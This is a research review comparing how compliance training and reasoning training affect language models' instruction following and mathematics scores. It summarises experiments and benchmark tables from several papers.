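In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) started from Cohere's seven-billion-parameter model Command R7B, after further tuning on mathematics and code. They trained it on about 56,000 prompts with IFEval's 25 kinds of demand and no mathematics problems. In one version, an ordinary program checked whether answers met the demands. In another, a 20-billion-parameter language model checked each answer against a list of requirements, which could include its content. For comparison, they used supervised tuning, in which Command R7B learned to copy answers from a 120-billion-parameter model.

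| Training | IFEval (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.9 | 87.6 | 35.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, program as checker | 88.9 | 87.8 | 36.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, model as checker | 84.2 | 89.6 | 39.3 |
| Supervised tuning on a stronger model's answers | 81.9 | 83.6 | 31.8 |

Neither form of reinforcement learning lowered scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, or AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems a year. Scores didn't fall even when the checker was a program that didn't assess the quality of answers, so content checks can't be the reason the model's reasoning was preserved. Scores rose when a model did the checking, but the increases are small enough to be partly luck, especially on AIME.

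Supervised tuning lowered both mathematics scores by about four points, even though the model was trained to copy answers from a much larger model reasoning at its highest setting. Dash and colleagues suggest that copying forces a model to match another model's way of writing, which can overwrite earlier skills. Reinforcement learning only makes the model's own successful answers more likely.

Developers had submitted the Open LLM Leaderboard's models by March 2025, only four months after *Tulu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The models' compliance therefore probably came mostly from supervised or preference tuning, so the loss from supervised tuning may be the more relevant result for them. That loss isn't inevitable, however, because Tülu 3's instruction tuning was also supervised, and its compliance data did little harm as part of a broad mix.

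Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, found that reasoning weakened even with reinforcement learning. They trained two pretrained models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and rewarded an answer only if it met every demand. The number of AIME problems the models solved at least once fell steadily during training, whether they had four attempts at each problem or 32.

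Counting any success in 32 attempts is a sensitive measure for hard problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)³²

When p, the accuracy per attempt, is 2%, the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts is 48%. When p is 1%, the chance is 28%, so this one-point drop in accuracy lowers the measure by 20 points. The measure would be useless on MuSR, because random guessing would almost certainly pick the right suspect at least once.

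Average accuracy changed less when Wei and colleagues tested separate versions of Qwen3-8B-Base on two sets of mathematics problems with added demands. After compliance training, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.7% on one set and fell from 46.7% to 43.8% on the other. With 290 prompts, these changes may be due to chance. In another experiment, however, they trained a model on mathematics and then on compliance, and its average accuracy in mathematics dropped sharply. Limiting how far the model could move from its earlier behaviour preserved most of its mathematical ability but gave the smallest gains in compliance.

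### A change in the first few words

Wei and colleagues found that the loss came from a change in how the models began their answers. Before compliance training, the models often started a mathematics answer by working through the problem step by step. During training, they increasingly started with the result. By the end, "Answer" was the most likely first word on AIME problems for both models. Before training, its probability was about 1.9% for Qwen3-8B-Base and about 0.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

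The rest of the response changed much less. Wei and colleagues took text written by the original models and compared each version's next-word predictions at every position. On AIME problems, the predictions differed 70 times as much at the first position as at later positions for one model, and 107 times as much for the other.

To test whether the opening mattered, the researchers forced the compliance-trained models to begin with a step-by-step opening, without changing any parameters. Both models solved more AIME and MATH-500 problems within 32 attempts. The training had therefore left at least some of the models' reasoning ability intact but made them less likely to use it.

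In the reverse experiment, forcing the original Qwen3-8B-Base to open with a direct answer made it solve fewer problems, but doing the same to Qwen2.5-Math-7B made no difference or helped. A direct opening doesn't always prevent a model from working through the problem afterwards. Wei and colleagues ran each training setup only once, so some of the differences between models may be due to chance.

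Wei and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the base model to match the word probabilities of the fully compliance-trained model. On 128 problems from MATH-500, the copy's accuracy fell from 34.3% to 8.8%, and the share of responses that took a shortcut rose from 4.5% to 18.8%. When they instead used a version from only 20 steps into the compliance training as the model to match, accuracy was about one point higher than the original model's.

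Command R7B most likely escaped the damage because it had already learned to reason. It solved 87.6% of the MATH-500 problems before compliance training, whereas the pretrained model in the copying experiment solved about a third of its sample. Dash and colleagues' tuning on mathematics and code had presumably made step-by-step solutions by far the most likely response to a problem, so a rare alternative like "Answer" had little chance of replacing them. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by giving both kinds of model the same compliance training. Wei and colleagues tried something similar by tuning a model on 50 correct step-by-step solutions before the compliance training. This delayed the switch to direct answers, but by step 100 every answer was direct.

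A separate chain of thought may also help. Compliance checks usually apply to the final answer, so a reasoning model can meet a word limit by shortening the answer while still reasoning at length beforehand. This idea fits some of Yoon and colleagues' results on AdvancedIF, a benchmark on which a language model grades each answer against a detailed list of requirements. Without a chain of thought, compliance training lowered the share of prompts on which Qwen3-1.7B met every requirement from 18.1% to 12.4%. With one, the share fell only from 23.9% to 23.6%. Qwen3-4B's score fell by about two points without a chain of thought and rose by more than three with one. However, these tests measure instruction following, so they show that a chain of thought protects the answers but not that the reasoning itself is unharmed.

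### Does tuning shorten answers?

The fine-tuning explanation assumes that training for compliance also makes answers shorter, but the effect on length depends on the kind of training. After instruction tuning, answers are about as long as the examples the model learned from. Preference tuning tends to make them longer, because the people and language models that compare answers often favour the longer one. The Tülu 3 researchers used a version of preference tuning that adjusts for length, partly to counteract this bias.

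Rewarding compliance alone can make answers much shorter. Yoon and colleagues measured the length of Qwen3-1.7B's answers on IFBench under several kinds of reward:

| Reward | IFBench (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Compliance alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Compliance, with a bonus for probable text | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
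| Compliance, with a bonus for probable text up to a limit | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Tuning for compliance alone cut the answers' length by about two thirds and their quality score by almost half. Across all five of Yoon and colleagues' settings, quality fell most on demands about individual words, where the answers also became much shorter. A short answer gives a model fewer chances to break such a demand. For example, it is easier to avoid repeating a word in a ten-word answer than in a 300-word one.

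In the third row, the model earned a bonus for text to which the original model assigned a high probability as an answer to the request without its demands. The model learned to repeat phrases, because repetition is easy to predict. Its answers became more than three times as long as the original ones, and their quality was the lowest in the table. In the last row, the bonus stopped when the text became more probable than a normal answer, which prevented the repetition. Quality recovered, but most of the gain in compliance disappeared.

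Length is therefore a poor measure of what an answer contains. A model can shorten a solution by leaving out text that adds nothing, such as a restatement of the question, or by leaving out steps it needs. Whether training separates the two depends on the reward. Suppose that a reward gives one point for a correct result and subtracts a small cost c for each token. A step that takes n tokens and raises the chance of a correct result by d then changes the expected reward by:

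d − c × n

As an invented example, if the penalty c is 0.0002 per token, a 200-token step is worth keeping only if it raises the chance of success by more than four percentage points. Training would remove a step that only restates the question but keep one that turns a likely failure into a likely success. If the penalty were too high, training would remove useful steps as well.

A compliance reward has no term for correctness. If a program checks only that an answer has at most 100 words, it gives no credit for either a vital step or an empty phrase. This matches what happened to Wei and colleagues' models, which left out working that would have helped them solve problems. The damage came from a reward that ignored correctness, so it doesn't show that concise answers are bad for reasoning in general. A developer who wants short answers could reward brevity only when the result is right.

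### How much does MuSR depend on written reasoning?

Even if compliance training makes models write out less reasoning, this would lower their MuSR scores only if writing it out had helped. The main finding of *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) is that a chain of thought "helps mainly on math and symbolic reasoning". In a math problem, each step uses the result of the one before, so a model that skips the written working has to do all the steps at once. MuSR's stories also involve many steps, but much of the difficulty lies in noticing which details matter and applying common sense.

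Sprague and colleagues' results for GPT-4 on the murder mysteries support the same conclusion. Asking the model to think step by step raised its score by less than one point, far less than explaining what to look for (means, motive and opportunity). With about 250 mysteries, chance alone moves a score by about three points, so the true benefit of asking for step-by-step thinking could be zero or several points. On these figures, a model that lost its tendency to reason in writing would score only slightly lower on MuSR, while one that stopped applying the instructions in the prompt could score much lower.

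There are two reasons for caution. First, GPT-4 may have needed its chain of thought to use the explanation, since checking each suspect against three criteria is hard without writing anything down. Second, GPT-4 dates from before developers trained models to reason at length. Today's reasoning models may gain much more from their chains of thought, and if so, they would also lose more without them.

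Mathematics is therefore a poor substitute for MuSR when testing the fine-tuning explanation. If a model stops writing out its steps, its mathematics scores should be among the first to fall. Yet Command R7B's didn't fall after reinforcement learning on compliance, and Tülu 3's fell by about a point. Only Jin and colleagues' experiment directly compares MuSR scores before and after tuning. Tuning on IFEval's prompts barely changed them, but the leaderboard's version of MuSR doesn't let models write any reasoning.

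The experiments support some parts of the fine-tuning explanation better than others. Tuning clearly can improve compliance, with large gains in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters but a gain of less than a point in the only 70-billion-parameter model. It can also make models write less, but the evidence for this comes from models of at most 8 billion parameters that were rewarded for compliance alone. Reasoning became shorter only in pretrained models working on mathematics, where skipping steps made hard problems harder to solve. For MuSR, no experiment has shown that shorter reasoning lowers the score, and GPT-4's results suggest that the effect would be small.

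## Does training for long reasoning weaken compliance?

Training for long reasoning often weakens compliance, but how much depends on how the model learns to reason. Models that learned by copying a stronger model's solutions scored 12 to 40 points lower on IFEval than the models they started from. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers caused little or no loss in most experiments, which suggests that long reasoning and strict compliance can be compatible.

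### Compliance on mathematics problems

In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) argue that models often become harder to control as they get better at reasoning. To test this, they built MathIF, a benchmark of 420 prompts that add demands to math problems. The problems range from the school exercises of GSM8K to all 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The 15 kinds of demand resemble those of IFEval, and each prompt contains one to three. For example, a model might have to solve a problem in fewer than 500 words, use no commas and end with the phrase "Any other questions?"

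A program checks whether each response meets the demands and produces two scores. Hard accuracy, like IFEval's score per prompt, counts only responses that meet every demand, while soft accuracy gives partial credit. Fu and colleagues also checked whether each solution was correct, with and without the demands.

They tested 23 reasoning models, including these ten:

| Model | Hard accuracy (%) | Soft accuracy (%) | Correct without demands (%) | Correct with demands (%) |
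|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 67.1 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1 | 61.4 | 68.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 62.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 60.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 54.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| s1-32B | 21.0 | 41.8 | 62.9 | 61.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 36.6 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 35.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
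| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 7.6 | 21.4 | 44.1 | 44.3 |

The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the demands in only about half of the prompts. Adding demands also made 21 of the 23 models solve fewer problems, with losses of up to 23 points.

However, models that were better at mathematics also tended to comply better. The correlation between hard accuracy and correctness without demands, calculated from all 23 models' scores, is about 0.77. As with the leaderboard's scores, this correlation could hide a trade-off among models of similar ability.

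Fu and colleagues also sorted the responses of four models by whether the solution was correct and whether it met every demand. They found fewer responses that did both than responses that did only one, and concluded that models often sacrifice one goal for the other. But the same pattern can appear when correctness and compliance are independent. For example, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B met every demand on 17.1% of prompts and solved 31.7%. If these were independent, it would do both on 5.4% of prompts, only comply on 11.7% and only solve the problem on 26.3%.

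### Models before and after reasoning training

Comparing a model with the one it was trained from gives better evidence about the effect of training. Fu and colleagues ran IFEval on three reasoning models and the instruction-tuned models they came from. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.4%, and its reasoning version, R1-Distill-Llama-70B, scored 78.7%. In each of the other two pairs, the reasoning model scored about 23 points lower.

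All three reasoning models were trained by distillation, a form of supervised tuning in which a model is trained to imitate a stronger model's answers. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares four models before and after distillation on a wider range of abilities. One of the tests, StrongReject, measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Each cell shows the scores before and after distillation, in percent.

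| Starting model | Distilled model | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | OpenThinker-7B | 67.8 → 34.2 | 54.4 → 39.0 | 95.2 → 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | OpenThinker-32B | 77.3 → 54.2 | 67.1 → 58.1 | 95.0 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1.1-32B | 77.3 → 37.3 | 67.1 → 43.8 | 95.0 → 49.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89.8 → 76.9 | 70.5 → 71.6 | 95.6 → 89.2 |

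Scores for three of the four models fell a lot on all three tests. This looks more like general forgetting of earlier training than a specific conflict between reasoning and compliance, because a model can both reason well and refuse harmful requests.

The 70-billion-parameter model is harder to explain this way. It kept its MMLU-Pro score and most of its refusals but lost 13 points on IFEval and 13 on the instruction-following part of the LiveBench benchmark. Zhao and colleagues think the model reasons mainly about content and overlooks the required format. In one example, the model interpreted the request correctly and planned a suitable answer, but added "the" to a closing phrase it had to reproduce exactly.

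Zhao and colleagues also tested QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason mainly through large-scale reinforcement learning. They couldn't measure what that training had changed, because the developers hadn't released the intermediate versions.

Fu and colleagues addressed this gap by training models themselves. They started from four small Qwen base models and about 40,000 mathematics problems. For distillation, they kept about 18,000 correct solutions by QwQ-32B. For reinforcement learning, they rewarded correct final answers, and in one version they added a small bonus for using the markers that separate the chain of thought from the answer. Each cell in the table gives hard accuracy on MathIF, followed by average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

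| Base model | Before | Distillation | Distillation, then RL | RL alone | RL with marker bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 / 1.2 | 7.9 / 4.2 | 7.9 / 12.5 | 9.5 / 14.6 | 11.0 / 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 / 13.6 | 7.9 / 23.1 | 7.6 / 32.8 | 10.5 / 28.4 | 14.5 / 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 / 18.9 | 7.9 / 14.4 | 7.1 / 24.7 | 8.3 / 24.9 | 7.6 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 / 20.7 | 8.1 / 29.1 | 8.6 / 40.7 | 7.9 / 32.6 | 7.9 / 32.7 |

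Compliance fell in 15 of the 16 trained versions, but usually by two points or less. With 420 prompts, chance alone moves a score of 10% by about 1.5 points. Three of the four models also rarely complied before this training, so the experiment could hardly have detected a large drop in them.

Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly got worse. Distillation halved its hard accuracy, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 5.5 points. With the marker bonus, it lost only 1.4 points, but its mathematics also improved less. The markers may reduce the loss because, without them, a model has to apply a demand like "use no commas" to all of its working, not only its final answer.

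### Four explanations

The losses after distillation are real, but there are at least four possible reasons for them:

| Explanation | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Forgetting: any narrow tuning can overwrite earlier skills | Train on the same problems by different methods, or on material without reasoning |
| Missing data: the training contains no examples with explicit demands | Repeat the same reasoning training with such examples added |
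| Distance: a long chain of thought separates the demand from the answer | Change the length of the chain, or repeat the demand, without changing the model |
| Small size: the model lacks the capacity for both skills | Give models of several sizes the same training |

Comparing a distilled model with its starting point can't separate these explanations, because distillation changes the training data, the writing style and the length of the chain of thought all at once.

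In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems in three ways. One version copied long reasoning by Qwen3-32B, and another copied solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode off. The third learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers.

| Training | IFEval (%) | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
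|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.2 | 60.4 | 13.0 |
| Copying long reasoning | 42.3 | 85.0 | 52.0 |
| Copying solutions without long reasoning | 41.4 | 77.2 | 16.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.0 | 87.8 | 55.7 |

Training a model to copy solutions without long reasoning reduced compliance as much as training it to copy long reasoning, so a long chain of thought wasn't necessary for the loss. Reinforcement learning produced the best of the three models at mathematics and left IFEval scores unchanged, although the training data had no explicit demands. The lack of such demands therefore wasn't enough to cause the loss, and neither was the model's size. The remaining explanation is that copying another model's text caused forgetting.

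This mirrors Dash and colleagues' compliance training, in which copying lowered mathematics scores and reinforcement learning didn't.

The main weakness of Huan and colleagues' experiment is that they used only one starting model and trained it once with each method. They also compared more than 20 existing reasoning models, and those trained with reinforcement learning generally kept more of their other abilities. But those models differ in many ways besides the training method.

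It is less clear what copying changes inside a model. Huan and colleagues measured how much each kind of training shifted the model's internal activity on tasks that need little reasoning. The average shift was 113.7 after copying solutions without long reasoning, 38.2 after copying long reasoning and 36.9 after reinforcement learning. The last two kinds of training produced almost equal shifts but IFEval scores 28 points apart, so this measure doesn't explain the loss. Changes in the model's word probabilities fit the loss better, because copying changed them much more than reinforcement learning did.

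### Forgetting without any reasoning training

If forgetting is the cause, tuning on material unrelated to reasoning should also damage compliance. In *InstructReplay* (2026), models that learned new facts through ordinary fine-tuning lost an average of at least 28 points on each test with written answers, including IFEval, where their responses also became less than half as long. When the researchers mixed the original models' own responses to general instructions into the training data, the average loss was no more than three points on any test.

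*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) also reports large drops on IFEval after ordinary fine-tuning. In one case, Qwen3-4B's average response shrank from 1,721 to 572 characters. The paper suggests that shorter responses may explain part of the drop, which makes sense because some IFEval prompts set a minimum length. Compliance can therefore fall when tuning shortens responses as well as when it lengthens them.

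Outside mathematics, too, reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than supervised tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares the two methods on three training tasks, using AlpacaEval win rates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a win rate of 41.6%. Supervised tuning on Countdown, a number puzzle, lowered it to 0.0%, but it was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on the same task. Supervised tuning on IFEval lowered the win rate to 23.5%, so even compliance training can cause this kind of forgetting.

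### Missing examples of explicit demands

Even if forgetting weakens compliance, missing data could contribute too. Training that never includes explicit demands does nothing to teach a model to meet them, and practice might restore the compliance that copying has damaged. Two developers have published scores from successive stages of training, which give some indirect evidence.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports scores for several versions of a 671-billion-parameter model. R1-Zero is a separate model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. The other four rows show successive stages of the main model.

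| Version | Latest training | IFEval (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 46.6 | 77.9 |
| R1-Dev1 | Supervised tuning on a small starter set | 71.7 | 59.0 |
| R1-Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 |
| R1-Dev3 | Supervised tuning on reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general tasks | 83.3 | 79.8 |

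Between Dev1 and Dev2, reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points and left the IFEval score almost unchanged. This agrees with Huan and colleagues' result, though the model here is almost 50 times as large as theirs. The last two training stages improved both reasoning and instruction following.

R1-Zero reasons well but complies badly. This could reflect a trade-off, or R1-Zero may never have learned to comply. The table can't settle which, because it has no IFEval score for the pretrained model. The small starter set raised Dev1's IFEval score 25 points above R1-Zero's but made its AIME score much lower.

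The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) follows Qwen3-32B through the last three of its four training stages. The first stage teaches the model to write long chains of thought, and the second is reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The third stage adds the ability to answer without thinking. It uses supervised tuning on two kinds of example: long reasoning that the model itself wrote, and direct answers to many kinds of request, including instruction following. The fourth stage is reinforcement learning on more than 20 general tasks, some of which reward the model for obeying demands about format and length. These are the scores with thinking switched on:

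| Test | After stage 2 (%) | After stage 3 (%) | After stage 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Multi-IF (instructions over several turns) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |

The IFEval score rose by 12 points over the last two stages. It rose even in stage 3, whose instruction-following examples contained no thinking, so practice at answering directly seems to have helped the model comply after long reasoning too. Scores fell by 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench. Qwen's developers suspect that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and they accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

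Any trade-off here is lopsided, because the AIME loss is less than one of the test's 30 problems. DeepSeek's last two stages also added general training, and its AIME score rose by almost six points, so the small loss isn't inevitable.

The Qwen table has no scores from before stage 1, so we can't tell whether reasoning training weakened compliance. The 73.0% score after stage 2 could be a loss, a gain or no change. The table does show that a model can recover or acquire compliance while keeping most of its reasoning ability. Compliance can improve in smaller models too. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports that training on explicit demands raised the IFEval score of a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters by 16.5 points.

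Still, neither developer's table shows the separate effect of training examples with explicit demands, because each training stage changed several things at once. A clean test would run the same reasoning training twice, once with those examples and once without.

### Does a longer chain of thought make compliance worse?

Fu and colleagues sorted three models' MathIF responses into six groups by chain-of-thought length. In all three models, compliance was worse in the groups with longer chains. They suggest that a long chain puts more text between the instruction and the final answer, which weakens the model's attention to the instruction.

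But models also write longer chains for harder problems. Qwen3-32B met all the demands on 73.3% of the GSM8K prompts but only 18.3% of the AIME prompts, so difficulty could explain much of the pattern. The token limit may contribute too. Fu and colleagues stopped every response at 16,384 tokens, whereas Qwen's developers allow 38,912 on AIME. A model that reaches the limit before it finishes reasoning fails most demands because it has written no answer.

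Zhao and colleagues compared prompts on which each of five reasoning models did better than its chat counterpart with prompts on which it did worse. They report that reasoning chains were longer where performance declined. On IFEval, which has no mathematics problems, this was true of s1.1-32B, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B, but the two OpenThinker models produced longer chains where performance improved.

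Experiments that control the length of reasoning directly can separate its effect from that of problem difficulty. Fu and colleagues forced R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its soft accuracy on the GSM8K prompts fell steadily as they increased the number of forced continuations from two to eight. The problems and the model's parameters stayed the same, so the forced continuations must have caused the decline. However, this was a very small model, and the interruptions may have disrupted it in ways that naturally long reasoning wouldn't.

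They also gave the same model more reinforcement learning on mathematics, with different limits on response length. A response over the limit earned no reward, so low limits taught the model to reason briefly. In a third experiment, they repeated the demands at the end of the chain of thought, just before the final answer. The table shows the changes in percentage points. Compliance is hard accuracy on MathIF, except for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, where it is soft accuracy.

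| Intervention | Model | Change in compliance | Change in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training limit of 1,000 tokens | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +1.9 | −7.4 |
| Training limit of 2,000 tokens | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Training limit of 4,000 tokens | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.2 | +3.9 |
| Training limit of 8,000 tokens | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −2.9 | +3.7 |
| Repeating the demands | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +4.5 | −9.3 |
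| Repeating the demands | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | +0.9 | −21.9 |
| Repeating the demands | Qwen3-32B | +15.5 | −6.2 |

Compliance was best with the shortest limit and worst with the longest, as the distance explanation predicts. But the difference was less than five points, which could be chance with 420 prompts. The 4,000-token limit improved mathematics by almost four points and barely affected compliance, so mathematics didn't improve at the expense of compliance at every length.

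Repeating the demands had a much larger effect on Qwen3-32B. Its compliance improved even though repetition also made the chain of thought slightly longer, so length itself wasn't the main problem. The demands seem to have lost influence over the model's output, and repeating them restored some of it. But repetition also emphasizes a demand, so the gain may not come only from the demand's position.

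The losses in mathematics are harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues attribute them to greater compliance, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B lost 22 points while barely gaining in compliance. For that model, the interruption itself probably caused most of the loss. A useful control would be to insert an irrelevant sentence of the same length at the same point.

After distillation, s1.1-32B's IFEval score fell from 77.3% to 37.3%. The model still scored only 42.3% when Zhao and colleagues made it skip its reasoning, so distance can't explain most of the loss.

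### Small models and newer models

Some of the losses may be larger in small models. OpenThinker-7B lost 34 points on IFEval, and OpenThinker-32B lost 23. On MathIF, the hard accuracy of the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose with every increase in size, from 17.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 42.6% at 32 billion. But a good training recipe can make up for a very large difference in size. In the Qwen3 report, Qwen3-4B with thinking on scored 81.9% on IFEval, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 79.3%.

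Later training recipes often include a separate stage for compliance. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained two reasoning models from Qwen3 base models. After supervised tuning, each model went through reinforcement learning on human preferences, instruction following, mathematics, programming and software engineering, in that order. The final eight-billion-parameter model scored 90.2% on IFEval and 89.5% on AIME 2024, 19.4 and 5.9 points higher than after supervised tuning. The three stages of reasoning training that followed the compliance stage clearly didn't undo its effect. They may have reduced it somewhat, which these figures can't rule out because they compare only the start and end of the reinforcement learning.

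This model's IFEval figure is also the better of its scores with and without thinking. The 14-billion-parameter version, which always thinks, scored 81.9%, a gain of 12.1 points. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), scored 83.1% on IFBench after compliance training, and thinking improved its scores on instruction-following tests. Nvidia moved the compliance stage to the beginning because this training can make people like the answers less, not because it harms reasoning.

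*ROSS* (2026) provides the most direct evidence from a 2026 model. It describes further mathematics training for a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which learned from its own attempts at problems instead of copying a stronger model. The model's IFBench score rose by 1.3 points, and its programming scores also improved. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so the gain could be chance, but there is no sign of a loss. The result also fits the idea that copying unfamiliar text causes most of the forgetting. However, the starting version had already been through some reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the comparison wouldn't show any earlier loss.

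Nobody appears to have published compliance scores from before and after reasoning training for the leading models of 2026. Their high IFEval scores show that a model can both reason at length and comply strictly, but reasoning training may have weakened compliance before developers restored it. The experiments also measure reasoning mainly with mathematics, science and programming, so they don't show whether the training that weakens compliance would raise a model's score on MuSR.

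## Do reasoning and constraints interfere within a single answer?

Reasoning before answering can make a model violate explicit constraints, and such constraints can make it fail problems it would otherwise solve. Both effects are considerably smaller in the better-controlled comparisons. Most of the evidence comes from running the same model under two conditions, so differences in training can't explain it.

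### Reasoning before a compliance test

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran models with and without reasoning on two compliance tests, IFEval and ComplexBench. ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions that combine demands in sequences, choices and nested conditions. A model that fails one of these demands automatically fails any that depend on it. For the runs with reasoning, they used a longer prompt instructing the model to think step by step about the demands and to label its thinking "THINK:" and its answer "ANSWER:".

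The table shows the percentage of demands that seven of the models met.

| Model | IFEval, direct | IFEval, reasoning first | ComplexBench, direct | ComplexBench, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 66.9 | 62.1 |
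| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 69.8 | 67.0 |

Across the 13 models in the full results, reasoning lowered IFEval scores by an average of 5.6 points, and only Mixtral improved. Every model did worse on ComplexBench.

The longer prompt may explain part of the loss, because it also reworded the request and required two labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because it has a built-in thinking mode. With this mode on, it scored 0.4 points lower on IFEval and 0.8 points lower on ComplexBench.

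Li and colleagues read all the IFEval cases and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to see what reasoning had changed. Reasoning tended to help with structural requirements, such as valid JSON, and with requirements that go against normal writing habits. For example, one prompt requires a cover letter to end with exactly "Call me at 631-481-4867". Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the check by adding a full stop after the number, which it left out when thinking was on.

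Reasoning tended to hurt when a model focused on content and neglected a simple requirement, or when it added something helpful that broke a rule. Li and colleagues' two examples of this are less convincing. One prompt asks for a hotel advertisement without commas and tells the model to repeat the request first. With thinking on, Claude also repeated a final sentence that contains a comma, so it failed. The other prompt asks for an Italian haiku without commas. Claude's poem has none, but Li and colleagues counted it as a failure because its thinking contained commas. They say they scored only the answer, so it is unclear how many other failures came from the reasoning text.

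To explain the losses, the researchers measured attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model computes the next one. When two small models reasoned before answering, the tokens stating the constraints usually received less attention as the models wrote their answers. The drop was larger when reasoning led to a failure.

Some drop in attention is unavoidable because attention weights add up to one, so longer text leaves less for each token on average. If a model divided its attention evenly, adding 300 tokens of reasoning to 200 tokens of text would cut each token's weight from 0.5% to 0.2%. The difference between failures and successes is better evidence of interference, but it is only a correlation.

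Longer reasoning didn't lead to larger losses. For each model, Li and colleagues correlated the length of the reasoning with the change in score across prompts. On IFEval, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.15, so length explained at most about 3% of the variation in score change for any model. Fu and colleagues did find worse compliance after longer chains of thought, but they used mathematics prompts, where harder problems also lead to longer chains.

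### Switching thinking on and off

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, compared five Qwen3 models with their built-in thinking on and off, keeping the parameters and the request the same. The chat template turns thinking off by inserting an empty reasoning block, so the model goes straight to its answer. The scoring program checked only the final answer, so commas in the reasoning couldn't cause a failure.

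| Model | Passed, thinking off (%) | Passed, thinking on (%) | Fail to pass (%) | Pass to fail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 | 59.0 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 | 70.6 | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 73.8 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 | 76.0 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 | 73.9 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

Thinking lowered every model's pass rate, but only by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. The drop was small because most of the gains and losses cancelled out, even though between 10% and 20% of prompts changed outcome.

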